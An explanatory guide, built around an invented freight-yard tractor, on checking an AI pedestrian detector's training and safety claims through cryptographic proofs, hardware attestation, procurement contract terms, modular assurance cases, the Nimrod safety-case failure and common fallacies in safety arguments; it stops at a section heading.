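A zero-knowledge proof can convince a buyer that a developer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for neural networks. The developer commits to the data and parameters, and software rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations. Random challenges then test whether the committed values satisfy the equations, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. The buyer has to trust the cryptography and check that the equations describe the right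 calculation, but doesn't have to trust the developer or its computers.

ZkAudit comes close to what the yard needs. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to the dataset and the model, and proves that training on that dataset produced that model. An auditor can then request calculations on the committed data. The yard could ask how many images carry the labels "night" and "rain", and get a count with a proof that it is correct.

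The obstacle is how long the proofs take to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 iterations would take about 104 days.

Proofs of fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model, can handle larger models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of single training steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each step changed only a small part added to the model. The slowest proof took 249 seconds for one training example, plus 554 seconds to produce the commitments, but a verifier could check it in under 4 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times the time for the training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports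 only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses the test items, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a text of 512 tokens (word fragments) takes 131 seconds. A version for image models would help the yard if the sub-supplier refused to let the detector leave its own computers. But the proof does not show which data the developer trained on, and the sub-supplier would see the yard's test images, so the yard could not use them for another test.

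The largest model in Xia and colleagues' comparison has 31 billion parameters. That figure comes from a company's blog post, and the proof covers the model's output, not its training.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how attestation works on such hardware. When the program starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then verify what is running.

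For the yard, the procedure could be:

1. The yard's expert and the sub-supplier agree on a training program that hashes the data, trains the detector and hashes the result.
2. The sub-supplier runs the program in the protected area.
3. The program issues a signed record that links the hash of the data to the hash of the detector.
4. The yard compares the first hash with the sub-supplier's commitment and the second with the detector in the tractor.

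If the sub-supplier later compresses the detector to fit the tractor's computer, the detector's hash will change, so the compression has to happen in the protected area too.

*Laminator* (2024) calls such signed records "property cards". *PAL\*M* (2026) extends the approach to large datasets and to training that uses both ordinary processors and graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training.

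Attestation adds much less computing time than a zero-knowledge proof. Asad and Grunseid trained two language models, with 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters, on eight recent Nvidia graphics processors. Protection slowed each training step by 13 per cent for the first model and 11 per cent for the second. With a less precise number format, it slowed the first by 24 per cent. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed on a single machine. They did not test the machine's security or measure how long attestation takes at the start. On older equipment, only the ordinary processor may have a protected area. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that training a large model entirely inside such an area is often impractical, and proposes using the area to check random parts of the work that a graphics processor does outside it.

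The yard would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody had physically tampered with the machine, even though the sub-supplier has physical access to it. Training on a machine that a third party operates would reduce that risk. The yard would also need someone to read the training program because, as *Laminator* points out, attestation shows which calculation ran, not whether it was correct.

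| Method | Largest model measured | Measured cost | Could the yard use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training, plus repeated stretches | As an experiment, if the sub-supplier retrains |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues) | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per iteration | No |
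| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | Up to 249 seconds per step, plus commitments | No |
| Secure hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion parameters | 11–13% more time per step, or 24% in the less precise format | Yes, if the sub-supplier retrains on suitable machines |

The yard can realistically get a commitment and an inspection for the existing detector. If the sub-supplier has to retrain it to fix the rainy-night misses, the yard should ask for attestation before the new training run starts.

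### Whether the data suits the yard

Suppose the sub-supplier does all of this and proves both that it trained the detector on the committed 40,000 images and that at least 2 per cent of them are labelled "night" and "rain". *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes ways to prove such proportions without showing the data. The claimed proportion is correct, since 820 images are slightly more than 2 per cent. But if the inspector's sample is typical, about 580 of the 820 are artificial and have no drops on the lens, so the detector would still miss people on rainy nights.

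The proof establishes that this data produced this detector and that the labels have certain proportions. Whether the data suits a freight yard in the rain depends on what the images show, and somebody has to know what to look for. The yard could give the inspector these questions:

| Question | Answer that should worry the yard | Could a program find the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How many different people appear in real images of rainy nights? | Fewer than 60 in any combination of posture and distance | Only if somebody recorded who is in each image |
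| Do the artificial images have drops on the lens? | No | Not reliably; a person should look |
| What did the labellers do with blurred people? | They left them unlabelled | No; the inspector should read the instructions and check a sample |
| How high were the cameras? | Mostly outside the range of 1.8 to 2.2 metres | Yes, if the records include the height |
| How many people are not wearing high-visibility clothing? | Fewer than a third | Only if somebody labelled the clothing |

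The first two questions come from the yard's own test results, so it makes sense to test the detector before the inspection. The yard's managers should also have the night shift read the list. Those workers may know that people in the yard often carry umbrellas, which an inspector who has never worked there would probably not think to look for.

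## Contract terms and chains of suppliers

The sub-supplier in the invented example has to admit an inspector, hash its images or attest a new training run only if it has agreed to. As a law-enforcement lawyer told Powell and Oswald, "contract is king." Firms accept these obligations most readily while competing for an order, so the yard has to decide what evidence it wants before it chooses a tractor.

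### What to ask for, and when

| Stage | Who answers | What the yard asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Market enquiry | Any interested firm | What evidence exists, who holds it, and comments on the draft requirements |
| Tender | Every bidder | An outline case under the yard's own top claim; model and data cards; the names of sub-suppliers; a trial on the yard's recordings |
| Award | The preferred bidder, before the yard signs | The full case so far, with its gaps marked; access to the data or an inspection of it; records of failed tests |
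| Design reviews | The winner | An updated case, and a list of changes that affect its assumptions |
| Acceptance | The winner | The final case for the exact version delivered; the sealed test and the site tests |

The yard can learn from the market enquiry what it can realistically demand. If no detector maker will hand over its images, the yard can ask for counts and an inspection instead. A yard that finds this out only after the tender closes may have no valid bids. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people from government and industry for *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a paper for CETaS and Imperial College London. They found that government buyers struggle to describe the assurance they need, and that procurement specialists may not know what evidence they can request. Some buyers may assume that anything on sale has already been through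 assurance.

The trial at the tender stage can be short. Suppose the yard runs every bidder's detector on the same 600 recorded encounters, which take 12 days to collect, and drops any detector that misses more than two people. A detector with a true miss rate of one person in 1,000 has a 98 per cent chance of passing, and one that misses ten in 1,000 has a 6 per cent chance. The trial is far too short to confirm a claim of one in 1,000, but it is enough to remove the weakest bids. The yard should keep these recordings separate from its sealed test sets.

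Britain's AI Model Arena works on a similar principle. Karner and colleagues think such contests could help buyers identify the best models, but warn that AI is hard to test this way once it is part of a larger platform. The yard's trial likewise tests only the detector, without the brakes or the scanner.

A full assurance case is expensive to produce, and few firms would show their failed tests to a customer who may buy from a competitor next month. The yard should therefore ask only its preferred bidder for the full case and the failed tests, while it can still turn to the runner-up. Every bidder should agree in its tender to provide both if it is preferred, so that it can't dispute the requirement later.

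A fast purchase leaves less time for all of this. The British defence ministry's new route for software and AI allows three months to award a contract, compared with an earlier average of 6.5 years for contracts above £20 million, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) by CSIS, an American research institute. The yard would need 60 days of that time just to collect the encounters for one full test. CSIS recommends that each round of development under such a contract produce evidence in proportion to the risk, and that the project move to its next phase based on that evidence. This is workable if the buyer can still stop the project when the evidence is poor.

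### Model clauses and their gaps

Buyers can use model clauses instead of drafting every term themselves. The European Commission published a set in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a full version for high-risk AI, a light version and a commentary. Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* describes the clauses as useful to private companies as well, so the yard could borrow from them.

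One model for contract terms is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not state the Commission's official position. Another is Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, the city's draft terms for software that helps officials make decisions about residents or staff. Amsterdam's audit clause is nearly the same as the Commission's.

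| Subject | Existing model | What the yard should add |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | EU: documents that let a third party assess compliance, with new versions as the system changes | The argument itself, updated with every change |
| Tests | EU: limits set in advance, tests at the buyer's site on request, signed and dated reports | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones |
| Audit | Both: once a year, with staff interviews and access to premises; EU: also after a substantial modification | An audit before acceptance and after any injury |
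| Supplier's data | EU: handover on request, unless an annex exempts the dataset | Inspection and a commitment to the dataset if the images are exempt |
| Buyer's data | Both: the supplier may use it only for this contract unless the parties agree otherwise | A ban on training with the yard's sealed test recordings |
| Provenance | EU: where the data came from, how people selected and labelled it, and any existing model the developer started from | The same from every sub-supplier, with gaps marked as unknown |
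| Faults | EU: the supplier corrects any breach of the terms at once and informs the buyer | A deadline in hours, and notice of faults found at other customers' sites |
| After an accident | Powell and Oswald: preserve a snapshot of the system | The exact model, settings and sensor recordings, before anyone repairs or updates the tractor |

The snapshot matters because a developer can replace a model overnight. If a tractor hits someone on Monday and the supplier installs a new detector on Tuesday, investigators may never be able to reproduce the failure. The sub-supplier should keep every model version it releases to the yard, along with that version's hash.

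Amsterdam's terms let a supplier give its source code to an independent auditor appointed by the city, instead of to the city itself, if the supplier pays any extra cost. The yard could offer the sub-supplier the same choice for its images. The city must also destroy confidential material after the audit, unless the law requires the city to keep it or the city needs it for a dispute.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has a contract clause for large language models, not vehicles, that took effect on 19 October 2026. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially degrades the model's performance (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*) and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause (Wiley, a law firm, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). At the yard, tractors would meet about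 150 people in 72 hours, so the supplier should phone the same day about a fault in the detector. The yard should also reserve the right to suspend use at any time, as the government does.

The European clauses have three weaknesses for a buyer of a dangerous machine. They let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas the yard's managers have already set a limit of one collision in 50 years. They define delivery as the moment the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions. They also contain no terms on acceptance, payment or liability for injuries, so the main contract has to include them.

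They also leave the required accuracy to an annex that is blank except for an instruction to fill it in. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objects that only a few well-resourced, highly skilled public buyers could complete such annexes well, and that they would hardly need the clauses. The rest would refer to a standard or negotiate with the vendor, and so end up taking somebody else's rules. That is a fair criticism of clauses meant to help inexperienced buyers. The yard has already done the work, and could write:

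- The detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters, at 95 per cent confidence.
- "Encounter" and "miss" have the meanings given in the detector's safety requirements.
- The yard runs the test on its own recordings, which match its measured mix of day, dry night and rainy night.
- The supplier may make two attempts, and a version passes if it gets through 3,688 encounters without a miss.

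### Payment and warranties

Payment that depends only on passing tests gives the supplier a reason to hide failures. The yard can reduce this by paying separately for records and results. The schedule below is invented:

| When | Share of the price | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 20% | None |
| Design reviews | 20% | The case is up to date and the supplier has reported every test run, whatever the result |
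| Sealed test | 30% | The detector passes |
| Acceptance | 20% | The whole tractor passes its site tests, and the case describes the version delivered |
| One year later | 10% | The supplier has updated the case with the year's faults |

The supplier may also offer a warranty, which is a promise that a statement is true, with a remedy if it is false. Powell and Oswald suggest that warranties might sometimes make up for what a supplier withholds as a trade secret, although they add that incomplete knowledge may not be good enough in national security. Incomplete knowledge is not good enough for a tractor that can kill someone either. If the supplier warrants that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000 and it misses three, the yard can claim money once somebody notices, but the detector will still miss three.

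A supplier's willingness to sign a contract that makes it pay if a claim is false is only weak evidence that the claim is true. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the claim is false, and the contract caps its payment at £100,000. Signing costs it at most £30,000 on average, which is worth paying to win an order that brings £300,000 in profit. A higher cap would make signing stronger evidence, but a small firm might go bankrupt before it paid.

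A breach can also be hard to prove. The scanner stops the tractor for most of the people the detector misses, so nobody learns of those misses unless the tractor records them. The warranty should define a miss, say who counts them and give the yard the recordings. Amsterdam's terms require the supplier to declare that its software works "accurately and correctly" but give no figure, so the two sides could disagree about whether it does.

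Finally, two warranties may depend on the same unchecked claim. The tractor's supplier may warrant the detector's miss rate because the sub-supplier did, though neither has tested the detector in a freight yard. A reviewer should therefore not accept a warranty as evidence for sub-claim 1.2, which sets the permitted miss rate. A warranty is for settling who pays if the evidence was wrong.

### Reaching the sub-supplier

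The yard's contract binds the tractor's supplier but not the maker of the detector. The supplier has to pass the yard's terms on to that maker, but it may have bought the detector before the yard wrote them. The European data clauses presuppose that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets. If the sub-supplier started from a downloaded model, nobody in the chain has that access, and a supplier who signs the clauses unchanged promises something it can't deliver.

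CSIS proposes requiring vendors of larger systems to disclose their dependencies when the contract is awarded and whenever those dependencies change materially. The list would include third-party components, the countries where the computing takes place, and any foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other developers build on). The yard should request this list in the tender and ask each bidder whether its contract with the detector's maker already allows an inspection.

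Buyers and vendors disagree about how far down the supply chain duties should go. Will reports that the final GSA clause passes them only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That limit makes sense for a clause meant to protect the government's data, but it would not work for the yard, because the sub-supplier's model determines whether the tractor detects a person, even though the sub-supplier may never handle the yard's data. The yard's terms should bind any firm whose part supports a safety claim.

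If the sub-supplier won't change its existing contract, the yard can propose a short direct agreement that covers inspections, fault reports and preserved versions. Otherwise the tractor's supplier can switch to a different detector, or mark the missing evidence as an assumption in its assurance case.

### Matching guarantees to assumptions

Even a cooperative sub-supplier cannot write the safety case for a tractor it has never seen. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes that each firm write a case for its own part, as a module that fits together with the others. The component maker claims that its component has certain safety properties. The manufacturer claims that the whole machine is safe enough for its intended use, and the operator claims that it is safe enough for its actual use at a particular site.

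Each module has two kinds of interface, guarantees and demands. A guarantee is a claim that other modules may rely on, and a demand is a condition that something else has to meet for the guarantee to hold. For example, a detector's case might include a guarantee about its miss rate and a demand for ten sharp images a second. The camera's case would then have to include a guarantee that the camera supplies those images.

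The people who use the machine have to meet some demands themselves. In an example from Adler and Klaes, a detector uses an infrared camera to find workers by their body heat, so it depends on that heat showing through their clothes. No other component can ensure this, so the operator may have to restrict what workers wear. The yard should look for such conditions before it signs the contract, because it will have to enforce them every day.

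Learned components tend to offer weaker guarantees than conventional safety parts. Adler and Klaes note that the strictest class of conventional safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. In 2022 they put the usual error rate of learned classifiers between one in ten and one in 1,000. The system's case should therefore rely less on a learned part and more on the parts around it, as the tractor's case relies on its scanner. Their support for modular cases comes from a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, which shows that practitioners take the idea seriously but not that it makes machines safer.

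In the car industry, ISO 26262 allows a firm to develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The firm writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the carmaker checks those assumptions against the real design. If an assumption doesn't hold, the firms have to change the vehicle or the component, or show that the difference is harmless. When firms share the development of a vehicle, they also sign a development interface agreement, which sets out who does each safety task and which documents they exchange.

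For the invented tractor, the agreement could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| List the detector's guarantees and assumptions | Sub-supplier | Tractor's supplier and yard |
| Check the assumptions against the tractor | Tractor's supplier | Sub-supplier and yard |
| Check the assumptions against the site | Yard | Tractor's supplier |
| Run the sealed test | Yard or its agent | Tractor's supplier and sub-supplier, as a pass or fail |
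| Report faults found elsewhere | Sub-supplier | Tractor's supplier and yard |
| Keep every released version | Sub-supplier | Investigators, after an accident |

The first two tasks produce a comparison that the yard can read in a few minutes:

| Subject | Detector's case | Tractor's case | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Assumes at most 15 km/h | At most 10 km/h | Yes |
| Images | Assumes at least ten a second | Ten a second | Yes |
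| Miss rate | Guarantees one in 1,000 approaches, with detection by 5 metres | Needs one in 1,000 encounters, with detection by 6 metres | No |
| Lens | Assumes that it is clean and dry | Works in rain, with no wiper | No |
| Camera height | Assumes 1.5 metres, give or take 0.1 | 2.4 metres | No |

The miss rates are identical but apply at different distances. A detector that recognises a person 5.5 metres away meets the sub-supplier's guarantee but is too late for the tractor. The lens assumption is just as serious, because the yard's own tests linked wet lenses to missed people, and the sub-supplier would owe nothing for those misses under this guarantee.

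### A camera mounted too high

The yard wrote its data requirements for a camera 1.8 to 2.2 metres above the ground, where the supplier had planned to put it. The drawings at a design review showed the camera on the cab roof, at 2.4 metres, to keep it clear of spray. The sub-supplier guaranteed its miss rate only at 1.5 metres, so the original position was also outside the guarantee, but nobody had compared the documents.

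The difference of 90 centimetres changes what the camera can see. Suppose the camera points straight ahead and its view extends 15 degrees below the horizontal. At a height h, the nearest ground it can see is at a distance of

d = h / tan 15°

This is 5.6 metres for a camera at 1.5 metres and 9.0 metres for one at 2.4. Closer than that, the camera sees only what rises above the lower edge of its view:

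| Distance | Lowest visible point, camera at 1.5 m | Lowest visible point, camera at 2.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | The ground | The ground |
| 8 m | The ground | 26 cm up |
| 6 m | The ground | 79 cm up |

If a person is in view from 25 metres away, the detector will usually have confirmed them long before this matters, so the danger is to people who come into view late. If someone steps out from behind a trailer 8 metres ahead, the higher camera leaves their legs out of the frame in most of the seven images before the tractor has to brake. If someone is crouching 6 metres away, little more than their head is visible. A worker lying beside a wheel could be out of view altogether, and the scanner may miss them too.

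The wrong height can also cause wrong distance readings. Suppose the detector estimates distance from where a person's feet appear in the image, and it is still set for a camera height of 1.5 metres. It would then place a person who is 9.6 metres away at 6 metres, and the tractor would brake too early. Braking early doesn't endanger the pedestrian, but the tractor's assurance case also has to cover needless stops. An engineer can fix the error by correcting the height setting.

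Tilting the camera down by about 8 degrees would bring the missing ground back into view, but the detector would still see people from an unfamiliar angle. It would look down at about 18 degrees on a person crouching 6 metres away, compared with 9 degrees from the lower position, and the sub-supplier's guarantee doesn't cover the steeper view.

The yard and its supplier have several ways to close the gap:

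- **Move the camera down to 1.5 metres.** This restores the guarantee's condition on height, but the lens will collect more spray.
- **Keep the camera at 2.4 metres, tilt it and test again.** The yard's earlier recordings came from a lower camera, so it needs at least another 60 days to record 2,995 encounters.
- **Have the sub-supplier extend its guarantee.** It would have to collect evidence at 2.4 metres and perhaps retrain the model.
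- **Add a second camera at 1.5 metres.** This costs more, and the supplier has to show how the tractor combines the two sets of detections.

Moving the camera down is probably the cheapest option, provided the supplier also fits something to keep the lens dry, which the detector's assurance case already assumes. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before making any change that affects a listed assumption, and to pay for the new tests.

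### How much to demand

Every requirement costs bidders money, and small firms can least afford it. Suppose five firms have equal chances of winning an order worth £300,000 in profit before the cost of the assurance case, and a full case costs £100,000 to write. If every bidder must submit a full case, a bid earns £60,000 on average, which is less than the case costs, so a small firm has good reason not to bid. If bidders submit a £10,000 outline and only the winner writes the full case, a bid earns £30,000 on average after all costs.

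Contract terms on intellectual property may deter a small firm more than paperwork does. CSIS says some small firms depend on keeping their intellectual property, and recommends that the British defence ministry review terms that put them at a disadvantage. The ministry's ten largest suppliers receive 39 per cent of its procurement budget, while much of the country's AI talent works in specialist firms. Small firms can win places when the procurement route suits them, and they make up half of the 26 suppliers on one £900 million British framework for AI that supports military decisions. Where entry is difficult, buyers tend to return to firms they know. An interviewee from policing told Karner and colleagues that forces go back to the same handful of vetted companies, partly because they can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market.

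Large vendors object too. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had major issues with the June draft of the American clause, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI. The GSA then narrowed the duties that pass to subcontractors and exempted AI that contractors use only internally. It kept its right to test the models and strengthened its right to suspend them. Vendors have to do relatively little when the buyer runs the tests, so a buyer under pressure to simplify its terms should drop paperwork requirements before it gives up the right to test.

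Weak demands also hurt the buyer. A supplier that nobody asks for development records may not keep any, and the yard can't recreate them after delivery. It then has to test for longer or accept a risk it can't measure. Weak demands hurt careful suppliers too. If two firms claim the same miss rate but only one has paid for proper tests, the other can charge less, and a buyer who doesn't ask for evidence will choose it.

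Independent testers could spread some of the cost, since one laboratory can serve many buyers. CSIS wants the ministry to buy assurance as a separate service. Karner and colleagues say the market is still immature. Testers often can't see the training data, short contracts discourage them from investing, and buyers have no certificate to judge them by. Karner and colleagues' interviewees described AI assurance in defence as "nascent", and one had heard it dismissed as "standing still and thinking about the problem". British police gave the testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which passed it to a private company. A buyer should therefore ask who will run the tests.

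Clear demands can be cheaper to meet than vague ones. CSIS recommends publishing the minimum evidence for each level of risk, and Karner and colleagues suggest simple worksheets and training for small firms. Heavy demands are most justified when a mistake can injure someone before anyone can correct it, as with the tractor. The yard could pay its preferred bidder a fixed fee for the full assurance case, whether or not it then buys the tractors. A small firm could then afford to write the case, and the yard could still reject it.

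## How a reviewer tests a supplier's case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A hot-air duct had ignited fuel that probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it broke out in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer, an independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence had all signed off a safety case that relied on a fire suppression system in that same part of the fuselage.

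### How three organisations accepted a bad case

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the case was produced. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases from 2001, and the ministry's Nimrod team finished the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

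BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated the duct fire "tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepts full responsibility for the company's own failings and apologises for them.

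All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists specific errors that resulted. The last column adds a check that would have exposed each one.

| In the safety case | On the real aircraft | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither | Look inside it |
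| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | They used it routinely in flight | Ask a crew |
| Insulation covered the duct | It had gaps, and some parts were bare | Inspect an aircraft |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 | Read the maintenance records |
| The hazard analysis was ready to sign off | Many hazards were open or unclassified | Count them |

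Most of these checks depend more on access to the aircraft, its crews or its records than on expertise in safety arguments. But the air and ground crews at the Nimrod's base did not know the safety case existed, and the full version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

### Five questions, in order

A reviewer rarely has time to check everything. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2021), guidance for aviation regulators, advises assessors to read enough to understand the whole case, identify the greatest risks, and then choose which parts to examine closely. In the invented yard, the reviewer would spend most of their time on the claim about hitting people.

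For the parts that matter most, the reviewer can ask these questions:

1. Is the top claim the one the buyer needs? The reviewer compares it word for word with the buyer's own version, including the operating domain. "Safe when used as the manual describes" is a much weaker claim if the manual rules out rain.
2. Do the sub-claims imply it? The reviewer supposes that every sub-claim is true and tries to describe an accident that could still happen.
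3. Does each item of evidence bear on its claim? The reviewer opens the document and checks what the testers measured, on which version and in what conditions.
4. What would defeat the claim? The reviewer writes down reasons for doubt before looking at the supplier's list, so that the supplier's choice of doubts doesn't limit the search.
5. What contrary results exist? The reviewer asks the supplier in writing for failed tests, open hazards and complaints from other customers, and reads some raw logs.

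The third question can be tedious to answer, but a reviewer cannot answer it from a diagram alone. The Military Aviation Authority's manual summarises a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that it is easy to draw a box claiming that all identified hazards have been dealt with, and then cite the hazard log as evidence. For the Nimrod, anyone who opened the log would have found the claim was false.

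The Civil Aviation Authority's guidance divides the assessor's concerns into comments and deficiencies. A deficiency is a fault that would make the whole case unacceptable if it were not fixed. The distinction keeps a serious fault from getting lost among many remarks about wording.

### A tractor case with three faults

Suppose the yard's preferred bidder submits this case for its tractors, shortened here:

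| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The tractors are acceptably safe when they move trailers between the gate and the docks | Claims 1 to 5 |
| 1 | The tractors hit a person at most once in 50 years | Claims 1.1 to 1.3; a site trial of 600 encounters without a collision |
| 1.1 | A tractor never exceeds 10 km/h and can always stop within 6 metres | Speed-limiter tests; 200 brake tests with loaded trailers, worn tyres and wet ground |
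| 1.2 | The detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters | The yard's sealed test: 3,688 encounters without a miss |
| 1.3 | The laser scanner misses at most one person in 1,000 | 3,000 volunteers walked past it, and it missed nobody |
| 2 | The risk of hitting a vehicle or a dock is acceptable | Records of 5,000 manoeuvres, reviewed by the yard's managers |
| 3 | The risk from needless stops is acceptable | Site trial: one needless stop a day, none of them dangerous |
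| 4 | A tractor that meets snow, ice or fog, or strays from the yard, comes to a safe stop | The approved specification for the weather sensor; 50 tests at the boundary |
| 5 | Trailers stay attached | Coupling tests at twice the normal load |

The top claim and its context, which the table leaves out, match the yard's own, so the case passes the first question.

The second question reveals a fault in claim 1.3. The yard's version was about people the detector has already missed, but the supplier's is about people in general. Claims 1.2 and 1.3 could both be true even if the two sensors always missed the same people. In that case, the scanner would prevent none of the collisions that the detector's misses could cause.

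For the third question, the reviewer opens the weather sensor's specification. It shows that someone asked for a sensor, but it doesn't show that a tractor stops in bad weather. The only trigger it lists is an air temperature below 3°C, so nothing would stop a tractor in fog on a warmer day.

For the fourth question, the reviewer lists doubts about the sealed test. The supplier might have installed a different version of the detector, but the hashes match. The lens might also be dirtier in daily use than it was when the yard recorded the test, and the case contains no evidence about that.

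Because of this doubt, the reviewer checks the raw logs of the site trial for contrary results. The supplier had reported truthfully that nobody was hit, but the logs show that the scanner stopped a tractor for four people whom the detector had missed. If the detector missed only one person in 1,000, the chance of four or more misses in 600 encounters would be about 0.3 per cent. All four had met the same tractor, whose wiper had stopped working.

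In the corrected case, claims 1.1, 2, 3 and 5 stay as they were. The others become:

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tractors hit a person at most once in 50 years | Claims 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 1.2 | With a clean lens, the detector misses at most one person in 1,000 encounters | The yard's sealed test |
| 1.3 | The scanner misses at most one in 1,000 of the people whom the detector has missed | 3,000 staged approaches in situations that defeat the detector, after the supplier lowered the scanner's beam; no misses. Assumption: these situations resemble the detector's misses in daily use |
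| 1.4 | A tractor with a wet or dirty lens comes to a safe stop | The four misses and their cause; 300 tests of a new lens monitor without a failure; a lens check at the start of every shift |
| 4 | A tractor that meets snow, ice or fog, or strays from the yard, comes to a safe stop | 60 tests with a cooled temperature sensor and 60 in artificial fog, after the supplier added a visibility sensor; 50 tests at the boundary |

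Two of the three corrections changed the tractor as well as the document, and the failed wiper led to a third change, the lens monitor. The supplier also claims less in the corrected case. It now admits that nobody can be sure the staged situations match the detector's future misses, and the monitor could still overlook up to 1 per cent of dirty lenses despite passing all 300 tests.

### Fallacies that reviewers can learn to recognise

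A fallacy is a faulty form of reasoning that can look sound. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) sorts 33 fallacies into eight groups for engineers with no training in logic. The examples in the table come from the invented yard.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The detector is reliable because it seldom fails |
| Diversionary arguments | 300 pages on wiring and paint surround one page on the detector |
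| Fallacious appeals | A famous port has bought the same tractor |
| Mathematical fallacies | The supplier counts 400 encounters as 200,000 trials |
| Unsupported assertions | "Performance at night is comparable" |
| Anecdotal arguments | A video shows a tractor stopping for one worker |
| Omission of key evidence | The case leaves out the four people the detector missed |
| Linguistic fallacies | "Encounter" means one image in one chapter and a whole approach in another |

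The full list also includes the tractor case's three faults. Combining claims 1.2 and 1.3 without asking whether both sensors miss the same people is fallacious composition, inferring a property of the whole from its parts while ignoring how the parts interact. The weather sensor's specification is an irrelevant premise. Leaving out the four misses is ignoring available counter-evidence.

Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers read three published safety cases. In the case for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, the reviewers found 29 fallacies. More than half were reasons that did not support the claim above them. For example, the case gave four statements to support the claim that the design of the crews' training was valid, but three of them said only that somebody had specified parts of the training. In a case for the whole of European airspace, the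 reviewers found 14 fallacies, including arguments for the safety of each region that left out the handover of aircraft from one region's controllers to the next. In the third case, for a Swiss store of radioactive waste, the reviewers agreed on only two fallacies.

The reviewers often disagreed about where the faults were. In the vertical-separation case, one found 15 and the other 18, but only four were the same. This was partly because one reviewer stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring. But each also marked two examples of misleading language, and none of those matched.

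These counts show that fallacies occur in real cases, but not that the systems were unsafe, because Greenwell and colleagues judged only the reasoning and both airspace cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues also assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, so they left deceptive arguments out of their taxonomy. The Nimrod case shows why a buyer shouldn't rely on that assumption. A reviewer can find a bad argument by reading the case, but has to ask questions to learn about a hazard the supplier has chosen not to mention.

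### Trying to defeat a claim

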